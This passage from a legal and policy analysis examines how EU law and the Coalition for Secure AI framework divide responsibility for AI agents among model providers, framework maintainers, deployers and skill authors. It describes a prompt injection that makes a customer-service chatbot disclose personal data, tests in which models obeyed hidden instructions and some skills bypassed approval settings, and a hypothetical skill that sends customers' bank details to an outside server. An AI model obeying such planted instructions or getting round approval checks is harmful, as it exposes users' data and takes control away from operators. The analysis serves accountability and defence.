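The third law divides responsibility by a party's role in making or using AI. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) distinguishes providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems, and deployers, who use a system under their own authority. Anthropic is a model provider, a company that sells a finished agent is a system provider, and a business that uses the agent is a deployer. Someone who runs OpenClaw for private purposes is not a deployer.

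Model providers must document their models and give information to companies that build on them. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice names four risks they must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A provider that follows the code is presumed to meet the corresponding duties.

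Most agents count as AI systems, but most duties for AI systems apply only to high-risk ones. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its provider intends it for one of eight areas, such as education or the administration of justice. The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, make it robust and report serious incidents. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and have somebody oversee the system. The EU postponed these duties in June 2026.

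The same agent can sort email or rank job applicants, so its intended use is hard to determine. Under draft Commission guidelines from May, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer in one of these is not enough if the others suggest that such uses are allowed. A customer who gives the system a new, high-risk purpose becomes its provider. The original provider must then help with documents and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system in that way.

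The Act exempts free and open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk, fall under one of its bans, or are subject to the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. A company that supplies a component for a high-risk system must ordinarily agree in writing to give the system's provider the necessary information and help, but those who publish free and open-source components, other than general-purpose models, are exempt. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some documentation duties unless their model poses a systemic risk.

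Authorities can order the withdrawal or recall of a system that breaks the rules. Gardhouse and colleagues note that in some circumstances authorities can also ask other companies to restrict access to the API through which people use the system. This would work for an agent that depends on a commercial service, but not for one that runs entirely on its operator's computer. Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that the EU has enough staff. Its AI Office had 125 people in late 2025, against a goal of 140, and only some of them work on enforcement.

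### Responsibility without control

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that assigning responsibility can undermine risk management "when responsibility is decoupled from practical control". They cite the US, where software companies have shifted risk onto their users. They argue that the AI Act avoids some of this by giving each role its own duties, but that it assumes companies further down the chain can manage risks using information from those above them. A company that uses a rented model may need technical means, not just documents, to monitor and override the agent. The makers of tools that agents use often have no role under the Act, so it relies mainly on contracts to get their cooperation.

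The argument is weaker for open-source code, because a packager that is legally responsible for OpenClaw's code can change it without asking the Foundation. Giving the packager this duty therefore makes sense even though other people wrote the code. The argument is much stronger for models, because no packager can retrain a model it rents, and for operators who lack the skill to read code.

Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that model providers are best placed to handle some risks, because stopping a model from reproducing sensitive training data or generating prohibited content is more reliable than having every agent developer build a separate safeguard. OpenAI's figures support this, since GPT-5.6 Sol refused almost all hacking requests even without a filter. But in the HarnessRisk tests, how often a model obeyed hidden instructions depended partly on the framework, so a rule that left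 this problem to model providers would miss much of what framework maintainers can do.

### The Coalition for Secure AI's framework

Companies can also divide responsibility among themselves before anything goes wrong. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project with contributors that include Cisco, Meta, IBM and Anthropic, published a scheme for doing this in May. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) divides an AI system into five layers:

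| Layer | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Business and usage | Policies, legal compliance and decisions about how to use the system |
| Information | Data, and which data an agent may read or keep |
| Application | The product itself, its safety controls and its plug-ins |
| Platform | The servers and services that run models and agents |
| Model provider | Training, testing and known weaknesses of the model |

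The central rule in CoSAI (2026) is that each component should have exactly one accountable party. For each component, a responsibility matrix marks every party as accountable, responsible for the work, supporting or not involved. For example, the application developer is accountable for plug-ins and data connections, the organisation using the product is responsible for the work, and all other parties give support. This is meant to get people to ask which layer's controls failed and who owns the fix, instead of whose fault the failure was.

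CoSAI applies the scheme to a prompt injection that makes a customer-service chatbot reveal personal data. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility, and the platform provider for isolating customers' systems from each other. The application developer should have checked the input and limited the chatbot's access to data. The organisation that deployed the chatbot should have decided which data it could reach. A company could use this sensible division to find gaps in its contracts.

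CoSAI's scheme is less consistent about frameworks. It gives framework providers primary responsibility for safety controls around tool use, and lists sandboxing among their tasks. But its matrices for the information, application and platform layers give the framework provider only a supporting role. For the most autonomous agents, the framework provider shares accountability with the application developer, which breaks the rule of one accountable party. The scheme could therefore support either side in a dispute over who is responsible for OpenClaw's sandbox.

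CoSAI's scheme fits self-hosted agents poorly. It makes a customer who runs everything on a rented server accountable for nearly all AI-specific security. That would include a beginner who installed OpenClaw, the sort of person Gardhouse and colleagues worry about. The scheme also lists eight kinds of party but has no separate category for skill authors or the registries that distribute skills.

The framework has no legal force. CoSAI leaves liability and penalties to laws and contracts, and advises organisations to write the division of responsibility into their supplier agreements. It also recommends asking suppliers of agent software for evidence such as an independent security audit. A large customer can demand such evidence from a cloud company, but a business that downloads a free skill from a stranger has no supplier contract that could require it.

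### A skill that leaks customer data

Suppose a French firm with twelve employees starts selling a household assistant in January 2027. Customers install its phone app and forward their bills, and an agent on the firm's rented server reads them and prepares payments. The firm built the agent on an open-source framework run by a non-profit foundation. The firm also rents a model from a large American provider and uses a free skill for reading scanned invoices, which a stranger published in a public registry. In March the firm discovers that the skill has been sending copies of the bills, including names and bank details, to an outside server.

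The parties would probably have these roles:

| Party | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive | AI Act | CoSAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | System provider | Application developer |
| The foundation | Steward | Exempt | Largely exempt | Framework provider |
| The model provider | Outside the firm's product | Possibly a component manufacturer | Model provider | Model provider |
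| The skill's author | No duties if the skill is non-commercial | Exempt on the same condition | No clear role | No category |

The firm must report the leak. The Cyber Resilience Act covers its app as a product, and also covers the firm's own software on the server, because the app can't work without it. A skill that secretly copies bank details is very likely a severe incident, so the firm has 24 hours to send a first warning and must also inform its customers. Small firms can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline, but they can be fined for missing the later ones. The Act doesn't change the firm's separate duty under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours.

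If customers used the assistant only through a website, the firm would probably not have to report under the Cyber Resilience Act. A purely online service is generally not a product under the Act, and the EU's separate security law for cloud services mostly covers medium-sized and larger companies. The GDPR would still apply. The firm would therefore report the same leak to one authority or several, depending on whether it had made an app.

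Whether the foundation has to report depends on how the skill got the data out. If the framework ran an installed skill as designed, the foundation could deny that there was a flaw. Denying it would be harder if the firm had required approval for such commands and the skill had bypassed that setting, as some skills did in tests by Wang and colleagues. Even then, the foundation might have no duty to report before December 2027.

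The firm can protect every customer at once by removing the skill from its server, but it can't retrieve the copied bills. In March 2027 the Cyber Resilience Act's duty to fix vulnerabilities is still nine months from taking effect, so the firm must act mainly because the GDPR requires it to keep personal data secure. Nobody is required to repair the skill itself, and delisting it would not remove other businesses' copies.

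The firm is also the party most likely to pay compensation. Its customers could claim it under the GDPR, including for distress. The Product Liability Directive covers the assistant because the firm launched it after 8 December 2026, but the Directive does not compensate for a leak alone. If the skill had instead wiped the family records customers stored in the app, the customers could have claimed under the Directive without proving that the firm was careless.

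The firm could try to recover its costs from the skill's author, if it can find them. It could also blame the model provider, because the model obeyed the skill's harmful instructions. It is unsettled whether that makes a model defective, and the provider could reply that the framework presented the skill as trustworthy. Each side could cite the HarnessRisk results. The AI Act would add little, since preparing household payments is probably not a high-risk use.

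CoSAI's matrix assigns responsibility much as the law does, making the application developer accountable for plug-ins. That is fair in this case because the firm chose the skill, decided which data it could reach and could have tested it. The firm had less control over the model's behaviour, and the strongest protection it could have bought against problems with the model was a contract in which the provider promised help after an incident.

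An American firm serving American customers would face fewer duties set out in advance. The United States has no general federal law like the Cyber Resilience Act, and liability for faulty software depends largely on state law and contracts. State data breach laws might still require the firm to notify its customers. Gardhouse and colleagues discuss two newer state laws, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act, which place duties on large AI developers whatever their customers use the models for. These duties don't depend on whether an agent is high-risk, which can be difficult to decide, but only the model provider in the example would be likely to have them. If the firm were sued in California, it could not argue in its defence that its agent had acted autonomously.
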